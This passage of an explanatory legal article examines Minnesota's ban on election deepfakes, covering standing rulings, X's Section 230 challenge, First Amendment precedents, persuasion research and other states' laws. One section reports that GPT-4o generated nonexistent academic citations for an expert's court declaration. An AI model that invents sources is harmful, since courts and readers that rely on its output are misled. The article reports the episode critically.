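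Nobody had threatened to prosecute either of them. A federal court will hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. People can challenge a restriction on speech before anyone charges them if they intend to say something that the law arguably forbids and the Constitution arguably protects, and if the threat of prosecution is credible.

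Kohls did not meet that test. Provinzino held in January 2025 that his labeled videos were not deepfakes, so the law did not threaten him. On appeal he said he also posted unlabeled videos, but he had given the district court no evidence of them. He also argued that the law hurt him indirectly by making other people afraid to share his videos, which would reduce his income from them. Colloton noted that users had reshared the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and that Kohls had offered no evidence of deterred users or lost income. The number of reshares is weak evidence about Minnesota, since most of those users presumably lived elsewhere, but Kohls had to prove the harm.

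Kohls therefore lost because the judges thought his videos were legal. That was much of what he wanted to hear, but he didn't get an order that would protect him if a prosecutor disagreed.

Franson had standing because her repost carried no label. The state argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even without one, but both courts quoted the state's own expert against it. Jevin West, a University of Washington professor who studies misinformation, had written in his declaration that deepfakes are so realistic that "users often cannot tell" whether they are genuine. Ellison's office had offered his testimony to show that deepfakes are dangerous because they fool people, which undercut its argument about the video.

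### Why Franson's delay mattered

Franson still had to show that she deserved a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the lawsuit. Provinzino considered only one of the usual factors, irreparable harm, because Franson's failure to show it was enough to deny the request.

A speaker with a strong First Amendment claim can usually show irreparable harm, because the US Supreme Court has said that losing the freedom to speak, even briefly, is an irreparable injury. But a long delay in asking for an injunction casts doubt on whether the need is urgent. Walz signed the law in May 2023, and Franson did not ask for an injunction until 11 October 2024, more than 16 months later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota noted that Kohls had asked a court to stop a similar California law on the day that state's governor signed it.

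Franson explained that she had not understood how broad the law was until July 2024, when she saw another legislator's warning on X about its penalties. Provinzino wrote that this rang "especially hollow" from someone who had voted for the bill. At the hearing, Franson's lawyer added that there had been no elections in 2023 to trigger the ban, but Minnesota had held state and local elections that year. On appeal, Franson claimed only that there had been no federal elections. Colloton answered that her complaint described posting about politicians in general.

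Franson's best argument relied on the 2024 amendments, which took effect only about three months before she asked for the injunction. They added loss of office as a penalty, which is a serious threat to a sitting legislator. Franson had voted against the amendments, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argues that this penalty is separately unconstitutional. A court could reasonably have measured her delay in challenging that provision from 2024. But she asked the court to block the whole ban, and Provinzino found that she had not claimed the amendments changed her view of what the law prohibited.

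Provinzino also called Franson's harm partly self-inflicted because she had voted for the 2023 bill. This reason is weaker, because a vote for the whole bill did not show support for every section, and a legislator who regrets a vote has the same right to speak as anyone else. The Eighth Circuit rested its decision on the delay and treated the vote only as evidence that Franson had known about the law.

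### The expert who cited invented articles

On the day she denied the injunction, Provinzino also threw out the testimony of Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communications professor and one of the state's two experts. Ellison's office had filed written declarations from Hancock and the other expert, West, about the dangers of deepfakes. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, the challengers' lawyers alleged that Hancock's declaration contained fabricated material. Hancock then admitted that two of the academic articles he cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third.

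Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. The model apparently treated the word "cite" as an instruction and generated fake references, Government Technology reported. Hancock, who charged $600 an hour for the work, did not check them before signing under penalty of perjury. He normally used reference software to check the citations in his academic articles.

Ellison's office said it had not known about the fake citations and asked to file a corrected declaration. Hancock stood by the substance of his testimony. Provinzino accepted that the errors were innocent and did not object to his using AI for research, but she wrote that the fake sources had destroyed his credibility with the court. She refused to consider any of his declaration but let West's stay in the case.

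The episode embarrassed the state but did not affect the result, because Provinzino based her decision on Franson's delay. Neither professor's opinion had much bearing on that. Her order excluded Hancock's testimony only for the preliminary injunction. The quality of the state's experts will matter more if a court reaches the constitutional question, because the state will then need credible evidence that deepfakes do harm that a public rebuttal cannot repair.

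### The appeal

Both sides agreed to pause the case in the district court while Kohls and Franson appealed, and the judge approved the pause on 12 March 2025, according to Law360's *Judge Grants Stay In AI-Election Case During Appeal Of Injunction Ruling* (2025). Colloton later pointed out that the case could probably have moved toward a final decision during the year the appeal took. The challengers' lawyer told the appeals court that they had wanted "guidance" on their constitutional claims, and Colloton replied that the court did not exist to give guidance on questions it did not need to decide.

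The Eighth Circuit's ruling of 9 February 2026 let Minnesota keep enforcing the law, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. On 1 April, 15 days before FOX 9 published its story about the Schwarze message, the full court refused to rehear the case and gave no reasons. Provinzino had never dismissed the lawsuit, although MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* described the refusal as leaving a dismissal in place. She had written that a decision on Franson's constitutional claims "will eventually be made".

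The Eighth Circuit did not rule out that decision. Kohls may offer new evidence of standing, perhaps the unlabeled videos he mentioned. Franson may ask for a permanent injunction at the end of the case, and her delay in seeking emergency relief does not prevent her from getting one.

No court order therefore protected the sender of the Schwarze message. If charged, the sender could still have argued that the law was unconstitutional, and a judge would have had to decide that question, which the federal courts had left open.

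### X's lawsuit and Section 230

X sued Ellison on 23 April 2025, according to the federal court records tracker PacerMonitor (2025). Like Kohls and Franson, X argued that the law violated the Constitution. X warned in its complaint that platforms would remove "any content that presents a close call" to avoid prosecution, according to LegalReader's *Elon Musk’s X Sues Minnesota Over 2023 Deepfake Law* (2025). This is plausible because a platform loses little by deleting one user's post but could face a criminal case for leaving it up.

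X also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. It has an exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law, so X could argue that it bars Minnesota from prosecuting a platform over a user's deepfake.

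If X is right, the same protection could extend to some of the people and companies that handle a campaign text. A texting vendor that only delivered the message might have a good defense if its service counts as an online service under the statute. The protection would not cover a client, consultant or vendor who created the picture, because the information would be their own.

The word "user" could also protect some people who repost a deepfake. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), a defamation case, the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected a woman who had posted another person's article online. Franson could make a similar argument about her repost of the Harris video, though she sued on other grounds. It is less certain that someone forwarding a picture by ordinary text message is using the kind of service the statute describes.

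The Minnesota court has not decided X's challenge to the law. In July 2025 it paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit ruled on the Kohls appeal, but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*. In August, X asked for judgment on the Section 230 claim.

### The December 2025 ruling

Provinzino ruled against X on 2 December 2025 because the company had not shown that the deepfake law applied to anything it did. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the main passages of her order. She found no proof that X had the required knowledge or recklessness. X claimed to detect deepfakes with its own technology and through outside partners, but had not shown that either had ever reported one.

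X had even more trouble with the law's requirement of intent. It did not claim to leave deepfakes online in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and its lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X also could not rely on the ban on contracts to disseminate deepfakes, because Provinzino found nothing in its terms of service to suggest that X or its users had agreed to them for that purpose.

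Parts of X's case were in tension. To benefit from Section 230, X wanted to show that the deepfakes on its site were other people's speech. It said it mostly left users to correct misleading posts through replies and Community Notes, which are explanatory notes that users write and attach to posts. But appearing passive made X look less like a company that might knowingly spread a deepfake to change an election.

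A prosecutor might describe X less innocently than X, for obvious reasons, described itself. Musk had shared the Harris video without its label, and the prosecutor could argue that his political aims are evidence of his company's intent.

Press accounts differ on the form of the ruling. MediaPost reported that Provinzino threw out the Section 230 claim. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) described the ruling as a denial of X's request for judgment. Weld's description fits the order better, since Provinzino wrote that she could not find "as a matter of law" that X had plausibly shown the required knowledge or recklessness. FindLaw reported that she had dismissed a Fourteenth Amendment claim, which seems to be a mistake, because X's argument that a federal statute overrides the state law does not depend on that amendment. All three reported that X lost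 for lack of standing. The ruling did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the deepfake ban or whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

X had more success in California that August, when a federal judge held that Section 230 blocked a state law requiring large platforms to take down election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The California law imposed a duty directly on platforms, so X could easily show that it was affected. Minnesota's law applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake but requires proof of a guilty mind, which makes it harder for a platform to challenge in advance.

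X later filed an amended complaint. In September 2026, Ellison asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. As of 5 December 2026, no ruling on that request had been found.

On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a different Minnesota law, the ban on AI-generated fake nudes, at the request of X.AI, Musk's AI company, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order did not affect section 609.771, the election deepfake law. X.AI had asked for an emergency order before the ban took effect, so it avoided the delay that had hurt Franson's case.

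### A law that deters without threatening

Ellison has tried to end both lawsuits by arguing that the people suing face no credible threat of prosecution. That is an awkward position for the state, because criminal laws deter people partly through fear of prosecution. Maye Quade, who wrote the law, responded to X's lawsuit in 2025 by saying that of course Musk was upset, because the law "prevents him from spreading deepfakes" intended to harm candidates, Fortune reported. Her statement seems hard to reconcile with the argument that his company faces no credible threat.

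The state has a good answer to X. The law deters people who know that an item is fake and want it to affect an election, and X says it has no such aim. Maye Quade was talking about Musk, who posts political material under his own name, but the plaintiff is X, which carries all users' posts. A law can deter Musk without putting X at risk, just as a law against mailing threats can deter the people who write them without endangering the post office.

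X can reply that it should not have to admit to a crime to challenge the law. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a case about Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. The Court let the group that sued proceed even though it insisted its statements were true. But someone had already filed an official complaint against that group, and a state panel had found probable cause that it had broken the law. X has not reported anything similar in Minnesota. Its fear of being wrongly accused would be more convincing if a candidate or prosecutor had demanded that it remove a particular deepfake and threatened to take X to court.

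The state's answer works less well against Franson, who chose to post the Harris video herself. Larson, the county attorney, told the court that he was not investigating anyone under the law and had no present intention of enforcing it. Provinzino gave that statement no weight because Larson had not pointed to an official policy or a long history of leaving the law unused, and a prosecutor can later change his mind. A promise from Ellison or Larson also would not stop another county's attorney from filing charges or a candidate from seeking an injunction.

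Provinzino's approach is sensible. If an informal assurance could end a lawsuit, the state could keep a law on the books to discourage speech and withdraw the threat only from people who sued. Everyone else would still have to guess whether the law applied to them.

Franson is the only one of the three challengers the courts have found to have standing, so she is the most likely to get a ruling on whether the law is constitutional. The district court was holding her case by August 2026 for possible coordination with X's, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

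## Does the First Amendment allow such a ban?

The First Amendment probably does not allow the ban in its present form. It strongly protects political speech, even when it is false, and the Eighth Circuit has ruled against two other Minnesota laws on false political claims. The state still has a serious defense, because a convincing fake photograph can deceive people who would doubt the same claim in words.

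### Why the Constitution protects some lies

The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and a federal law made that lie a crime. The government argued that false statements deserve no constitutional protection. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed and struck down the law. After *Alvarez*, the government can punish lies that cause a recognized legal harm, as fraud and defamation do, but it can't punish a statement merely for being false.

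The Eighth Circuit applied this principle to a Minnesota law in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). The state had made it a crime to put false claims about a ballot question in campaign material, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Groups that opposed school funding measures sued, and the court struck down the ban under strict scrutiny. This is the hardest constitutional test, and it requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The judges thought opponents could answer a false claim during the campaign, so the state did not need to prosecute anyone.

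Strict scrutiny very likely applies to section 609.771 too, because the test covers laws that single out speech by its content, and whether a picture breaks this law depends partly on what it shows. The 281 Care Committee precedent doesn't quite settle the matter, though Seaton, Dickey and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson*, asked the Eighth Circuit for "the injunction 281 Care Committee warrants". The earlier lawsuit challenged only the old statute's ban on false claims about ballot questions, not its ban on false claims about candidates. Unlike ballot questions, candidates can be defamed, and the law has long protected their reputations.

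### The case against the law

The challengers mainly argue that Minnesota had milder options than a ban. It could have required a label on AI-made political pictures, paid for public education about deepfakes, or left candidates to rebut a fake and sue for defamation. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) proposes that the state answer misleading pictures with "its own counterspeech". The Schwarze message fits this argument well because Schwarze could have texted the delegates that the picture was fake, and he had about six weeks after the FOX 9 story to do it.

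The law also does not cover a lot of similar deception, which makes it harder to believe that the state needs the law. A sender who writes "Schwarze campaigned with Nikki Haley" commits no crime under section 609.771, even if the sender made it up. The gap in June, when the ban does not apply, is another weakness if the aim is to stop fakes that arrive too late to answer.

The memorandum also argues that the law favors some viewpoints because it covers only deepfakes that the depicted person has not consented to, and candidates consent to flattering pictures but not to attacks. If Schwarze and Trump had both consented, Schwarze's campaign could legally have sent delegates a fake photograph of the two men together, and the delegates would have been just as deceived. The state can answer that consent matters because a deepfake takes control of someone's likeness. This is reasonable, but it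 relies on the candidate's interest in his own image, while the state mainly defends the law as protection for voters.

### Vagueness, overbreadth and forfeiture

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The challengers argue that the realism test has this flaw, but borderline cases do not usually make a law vague.

Another objection is that the law is overbroad. A court can strike down an entire law if it covers too much protected speech compared with its legitimate uses, even if the state could punish the challenger's own speech. The memorandum opens with an imagined *Saturday Night Live* sketch and says it would be a crime in Minnesota if the producers used AI. That is an exaggeration, because viewers who recognize a sketch don't believe the politician is really speaking. Better examples are a supporter who reposts a fake to condemn it and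 a fan who shares an invented but harmless picture of a candidate helping at a food bank. Both might be guilty on a literal reading of the law, though they aren't the kind of people the legislators described.

The forfeiture clause gives state and local candidates more to lose. A legislator unsure whether a video is realistic enough to count as a deepfake would risk her seat by reposting it, so she has good reason not to. The challengers also say the penalty permanently bars violators from state office, although the statute's clause on future offices concerns appointments. If a court found the forfeiture clause unconstitutional, it could strike down that clause alone, because Minnesota law generally presumes that judges can remove an invalid provision and keep the rest.

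### The case for the law

When someone writes that Schwarze is close to Haley, readers can consider who is making the claim and why. A convincing fake photograph seems to come from a camera rather than from an opponent, which makes it more like a forged signature than an opinion. In the preamble to its deepfake bill, the Montana Legislature compared a deepfake to forcing someone to speak on video under threat.

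The ban also leaves people free to express any political opinion. The sender of the message about Schwarze could have reported Schwarze's donation to Haley in words, drawn the two of them arm in arm, or used an AI picture clearly labeled as invented. The law restricts one deceptive way of making a point, whereas the ballot-question law in *281 Care* restricted the claim itself.

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials can win defamation damages for a false and harmful statement of fact if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The 2024 amendments gave section 609.771 nearly the same mental state requirement. The law also requires that the deepfake be realistic and intended to injure a candidate or influence an election, so it does not cover honest mistakes or obvious jokes. California made a related argument for its own deepfake rules, calling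 the fakes lies that cause "specific tangible harms" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

Section 609.771 only partly resembles defamation law. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. The comparison also fits the Schwarze picture poorly, because appearing with a former ambassador from one's own party is not disgraceful in the way defamation law usually requires, even if many delegates would have disliked it.

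The state's best argument is that a fake sent the night before a vote may sway voters before the victim hears of it, while a defamation suit would take months or years. Even with more time, a candidate who doesn't know who received a text can't send them a correction, and denying it publicly would tell everyone else about the accusation. Montana's legislators worried that a voter's opinion "may be irreparably tainted" by a fabricated scene.

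This reasoning, like Stephenson's similar argument in 2023, supports a short ban just before a vote much better than it supports the present ban. It would also be more persuasive if Minnesota had first tried a milder measure and found that it failed.

### How courts have treated similar laws

Since August 2025, federal courts have ruled on the free speech claims against four comparable laws. The challengers won each time.

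| Law | What it restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | Held unconstitutional, August 2025 |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | Deceptive media spread with reckless disregard for the risk to a candidate | Held unconstitutional, January 2026 |
| Minnesota's section 211B.075 | Knowingly false statements intended to stop people from voting | Preliminary injunction ordered for the challengers, August 2026 |
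| Montana's 2025 deepfake law | Unlabeled AI content meant to injure a candidate or party, or to deceive voters | Preliminary injunction for the challengers, September 2026 |

The California law was the closest to Minnesota's. Both define a deepfake by what a reasonable person would take for real, and both require knowledge or recklessness. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and cited the fake Biden robocall as an example of the danger. But he held that California had not shown why fact-checking, public education and existing laws would be inadequate.

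Mendez also rejected the comparisons Minnesota would rely on. Defamation requires real harm to a reputation, he wrote, while AB 2839 covered content only "reasonably likely" to hurt someone's electoral prospects. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. A privacy group that supported California compared AB 2839 to bans on impersonating officials, but conceded that it covered more. Mendez suggested that California could instead forbid lies about when, where and how to vote, or let only injured candidates sue.

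Minnesota can point to some differences from California's law, AB 2839. California let anyone who received a deepfake sue for damages, which Mendez thought would encourage malicious lawsuits. Minnesota lets far fewer people sue and offers no damages. Mendez also found AB 2839 vague because nobody can predict whether a fake will help or hurt a candidate. A false video of a politician promising open borders might please one audience and anger another. Section 609.771 mostly avoids that problem because it depends on what the sender intended. But Minnesota's penalties include jail, whereas California relied on civil suits.

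One detail from California supports the vagueness complaint. The state's lawyers said a voter "could have concluded" that the mock Harris ad was real, while Minnesota's lawyers argued that no reasonable person would believe it. If two states' attorneys disagree about the same video under similar definitions, an ordinary person could easily misjudge it too.

Mendez also ruled for X that month on California's takedown law. The Washington Stand reported that he did not address free speech in that decision, so it is little help on the First Amendment question.

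The Hawaii ruling followed similar reasoning. The judge objected that Act 191 punished a mere "risk" of harm to a candidate, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and found that the state had less restrictive options. *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, from the conservative think tank AEI, described the law as well intended but too careless about satirists.

### The Montana mailers

Montana's case involved pictures much like the one of Schwarze. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports that Accountability in State Government, a political committee, mailed flyers that showed three legislative candidates holding pride flags and wearing buttons with their preferred pronouns. The committee had used AI to add these details to photographs. As with Schwarze and Haley, the sender used an invented scene to link a candidate to something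 it expected voters to dislike.

The candidates complained, and Montana's campaign regulator opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, then sued. One day before the hearing, the regulator conceded that the mailers were satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. This is the winning side's account, since the institute represents Bartel. It also represents Kohls and Franson.

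Judge Susan Watters let the case continue despite the concession. On 16 September 2026, she held that Montana's law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and probably failed strict scrutiny, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on AI Challenge Watch's tracker of AI lawsuits. Her order protected only the committee and Bartel, allowing them to use AI ads they had planned for the general election, Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

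The ruling complicates the argument that labels are a milder alternative, because Montana's law allowed AI attack ads if they carried a label. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported that the state prescribed the disclaimer's wording. The challengers' lawyers attacked the disclaimer as compelled speech. The same lawyers oppose Minnesota's ban, which has no labeling option, so a legislature could fairly ask which kind of law they would accept.

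A label required of everyone may be the answer. Montana's label requirement covered AI content meant to injure or deceive, and California's covered satire and candidates' fakes of themselves. Mendez thought the California label, which could have filled the screen, would "kill the joke". He also objected that it singled out certain speakers instead of covering deceptive media generally. Neither judge had to decide whether a state could require a small label on every realistic AI picture in a campaign ad.

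### The Eighth Circuit on lies about voting

Judge Provinzino still has to decide Franson's constitutional claims and must follow the August 2026 decision. Rulings from California, Hawaii and Montana do not bind courts in Minnesota.

That case concerned a Minnesota law that, in the 60 days before an election, banned knowingly false statements intended to stop someone from voting. Minnesota Voters Alliance, an advocacy group, wanted to keep saying that people convicted of felonies cannot vote until they complete their sentence, including supervised release. State law lets them vote once they leave prison, but the group believes that law violates the Minnesota constitution. Anoka County had filed a claim for damages against the group.

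In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), Judge Stras wrote that any regulation of "false political speech" must pass strict scrutiny. The state had argued that false statements about who can vote deserve no protection because the truth is certain. Stras answered that Alvarez's claim to have a medal was just as certainly false. He also refused to recognize a new category of unprotected speech for lies about voting, because courts have no long tradition of allowing such bans.

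Minnesota could try to distinguish the deepfake law from the law in the Alliance's case on two grounds. First, the Alliance was taking part in a real legal dispute, and Stras objected to the state making one side of it criminal, whereas whether Schwarze posed with Haley is a question of fact. Second, Stras thought rebuttal would work unusually well in the Alliance's case because the state has contact details for every felon under supervision and could tell them their rights directly. Nobody outside the sender's operation has a list of the people who received the Schwarze message.

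But much of Stras's reasoning also applies to section 609.771. He faulted the voting law for relying on criminal penalties and for letting opponents sue to inflict political damage. He also found it too narrow, because it banned telling eligible people that they could not vote but allowed telling 16-year-olds that they could. A court could find section 609.771 too narrow in the same way, because it covers a fake photograph of Schwarze with Haley but not an invented story about their meeting.

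The decision threatens the civil remedy most. The voting law let a judge restrain someone if there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that the person intended to break it. Stras called this a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it occurs, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. He was especially troubled that an early order might last until the election had passed and the speech no longer mattered. Section 609.771 sets a similarly low standard for suits against people who have not yet broken it. This makes the civil remedy, the part of the law most useful before a vote, among the easiest to challenge.

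The state did win on vagueness. The Alliance had objected to words such as "impede" and "interfere", and Stras replied that a law is not vague just because some situations are hard to judge. That ruling makes the vagueness challenge to section 609.771 less promising in the Eighth Circuit than it was in California.

### The order on fake nudes

The Eighth Circuit gave no reasons when it halted Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools in October. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) described the order as a single sentence. The district judge had found that X.AI waited too long to seek emergency relief, MPR News reported, although the company sued three days before the ban took effect.

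The order shows the court is willing to block a Minnesota law on AI images early in a case, even a law aimed at a serious harm. A commentator on MPR News (2026) had said that a law against fake intimate images is easier to defend than one against political deepfakes. But the two laws are too different for the order to predict much about section 609.771. *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) explains that the nudification ban makes companies that offer the tools liable regardless of what they knew. Section 609.771, by contrast, punishes only people with a guilty mind.

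### Do political deepfakes change opinions?

Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that less restrictive measures would fail. Experiments on persuasion are therefore relevant, and each side can cite some of the findings.

*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 278 people in the Netherlands. Some of them watched a fake video in which a Christian Democratic politician seemed to joke about the crucifixion. They liked him less afterward than people who had not seen the fake, though their opinion of his party was about the same. This helps the state because it shows that one deepfake can damage the person depicted. But the study was small, and it measured attitudes right after the video rather than votes weeks later.

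A larger experiment helps the challengers. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), tested 5,750 Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Some saw a deepfake video, while others heard or read the same scandal. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing, and the video did no more damage to people's feelings about Warren.

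If that result holds for campaign pictures, Minnesota has a problem because it has criminalized one kind of lie but not equally persuasive lies in text. The state could reply that AI video has become much more realistic since the researchers made their clips, but it would need new experiments to show that this makes fakes more persuasive than text.

### Do labels and rebuttals work?

Labels seem to reduce a deepfake's influence, but not eliminate it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person, including some who said they believed the warning. This supports the state's claim that a label cannot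 fully undo the effect of a convincing fake.

Public education has a different drawback. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found, in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), that general warnings did not make people better at spotting fakes but made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos. A state campaign telling Minnesotans to watch out for deepfakes might therefore help a politician deny something he really said.

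Rebuttals also don't undo all the damage. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports a series of experiments in which people read negative information about a political candidate and then a correction. Participants accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never read the accusation, even when the correction came immediately. A delegate who learned that the Schwarze picture was fake might likewise have kept a vague sense that Schwarze was one of Haley's people.

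Thorson's result is good evidence for the state, but it might also justify banning many false statements that *281 Care* protects. Her participants read ordinary text, so those statements presumably have the same lingering effect. The Eighth Circuit knew that rebuttal was imperfect and still preferred it to prosecution. To win, Minnesota would have to show that corrections work substantially worse against deepfakes than against other lies, which none of these experiments tested.

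The experts in the California case disagreed on the same point. The state's expert described deepfakes as "sticky" and said they spread too fast for governments to answer. The challengers' expert pointed to X's Community Notes and the chatbot Grok as fact-checking systems that already work on a large scale. Mendez sided with the challengers. Their evidence would be less useful in a case like Schwarze's, though, because text messages don't have Community Notes.

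### A caricature and a convincing fake

A prosecution over the picture the legislators described should fail under the statute itself, because a caricature does not meet the realism test. If a jury convicted the sender anyway, an appeals court would almost certainly reverse, because Minnesota's interest in protecting voters from deception cannot justify punishing a picture that deceives nobody. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude magazine parody of the minister Jerry Falwell that nobody could reasonably have taken for fact. The justices discussed the long history of political cartoons, many of them cruel.

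A photorealistic, unlabeled picture would be a closer case. The sender would probably raise the First Amendment in a Minnesota state court, which would not have to follow the Eighth Circuit. The Minnesota Supreme Court has been more willing to uphold restrictions on harmful speech. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), it held that a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent survived strict scrutiny. In *State v. Crawley* (2012), it upheld a ban on false reports of police misconduct by reading the law to cover only defamation. Stras, then a member of that court, dissented.

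The state court could limit section 609.771 to defamatory deepfakes, as it limited the law in *Crawley*. A conviction over a fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe would then stand, but one over a fake photograph of Schwarze with Haley probably would not, because the image would hurt him with delegates without showing him doing anything shameful.

If the court instead kept the law's full scope, prosecutors would have their strongest case against a convincing fake sent the night before the convention, too late for Schwarze to respond. But the actual message was already in the news six weeks before the delegates met. Even if its picture had looked exactly like a photograph, the defense could have argued that Schwarze had plenty of time to tell the delegates it was fake.

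## How would other states and federal rules treat the message?

If the Schwarze picture was as the Minnesota legislators described it, most states that regulate election deepfakes would not have required even a label, because most of their laws, like Minnesota's, cover only fakes that look real. A few states require a label on AI-made campaign material with less regard to how real it looks. Federal law has no rule on AI pictures in political ads, although it may have required the sender to say who paid for the message.

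### Bans and disclosure laws

In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 had disclosure laws, which allow a deepfake if it is labeled as one. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas had bans, under which a label does not by itself make a deepfake legal, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Older articles often list only two bans because Maryland's took effect on 1 June, more than six weeks after the FOX 9 story.

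The line between bans and disclosure laws is not always clear. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a summer 2026 survey, also counts 31 states but puts Oregon among the bans. Underhill and Kuckuk listed Oregon as a disclosure state in *Deepfakes in Elections*, a 2025 presentation from the legislatures' association. MultiState's total includes laws that courts have blocked, so fewer than 31 states can fully enforce what they passed.

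MultiState found that most states with a time limit apply their rules during the 90 days before an election. Few seem to have anything like Minnesota's convention window, so an attack on a candidate in April would often come too early for the rules to apply.

Labeling a fake image does not stop it, or the accusation it makes, from circulating. The Kansas Press Association article describes a 2025 study that ran experiments on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. Warning labels made people less likely to believe the posts. Labels that only identified an image as AI-generated had little effect on how willing people said they were to share it.

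By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI in that election cycle. About seven in ten had no AI disclosure. Those ads did not necessarily break any law, because the count includes harmless uses of AI.

### Four state laws

The laws of Colorado, Louisiana, Maryland and Texas differ on almost every point that matters to the Schwarze message.

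| | Colorado | Louisiana | Maryland | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | AI-made content that falsely appears authentic | Ad makes a candidate appear to say or do something that never happened | Fake looks or sounds genuine | Video appears to show a real person doing something that never happened |
| Knowledge or intent | Knows that it is deceptive or false, or recklessly disregards the risk | Ad urges a vote for or against a candidate | Acts knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing a vote | Intends to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result |
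| Label | Required | Required | Does not make a deepfake legal | Does not make a deepfake legal |
| Period | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | None reported | None reported | 30 days before an election |
| Penalty | Fine of 10 percent of the money spent on promotion | Up to two years in prison and $2,000, if the ad damages a reputation or deceives voters | Up to five years in prison and $5,000 | Up to one year in jail |

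Texas would have posed the least risk to the sender. According to the statutory text in TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024), its ban covers only a "deep fake video", so it doesn't apply to a still picture, however convincing. A bill to extend the offense to images, sound recordings and text failed in 2025. The Texas crime also requires the same person to create the video and cause its publication, so a delegate who knowingly forwarded someone else's deepfake could be prosecuted in Minnesota but not under this Texas law.

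Maryland's law covers still images, but only if they look genuine, which a caricature does not. Even a photorealistic version of the Schwarze picture might have been legal, because a prosecutor must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law doesn't define that harm, and misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically count.

Louisiana's disclosure law excludes candidates for federal office, so it would not have applied to a US Senate race. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, the advocacy group's table of state bills, lists two deepfake bills that the governor vetoed in 2024, two years before the current law passed.

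Colorado's law covers candidates for federal office in the state, but it applies only to content that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), so it would not have covered a caricature. The message was also too early. With Minnesota's election dates, Colorado's 60-day period before the August primary would have begun on 12 June, eight weeks after the Schwarze story. A photorealistic version sent in late June would have needed a label.

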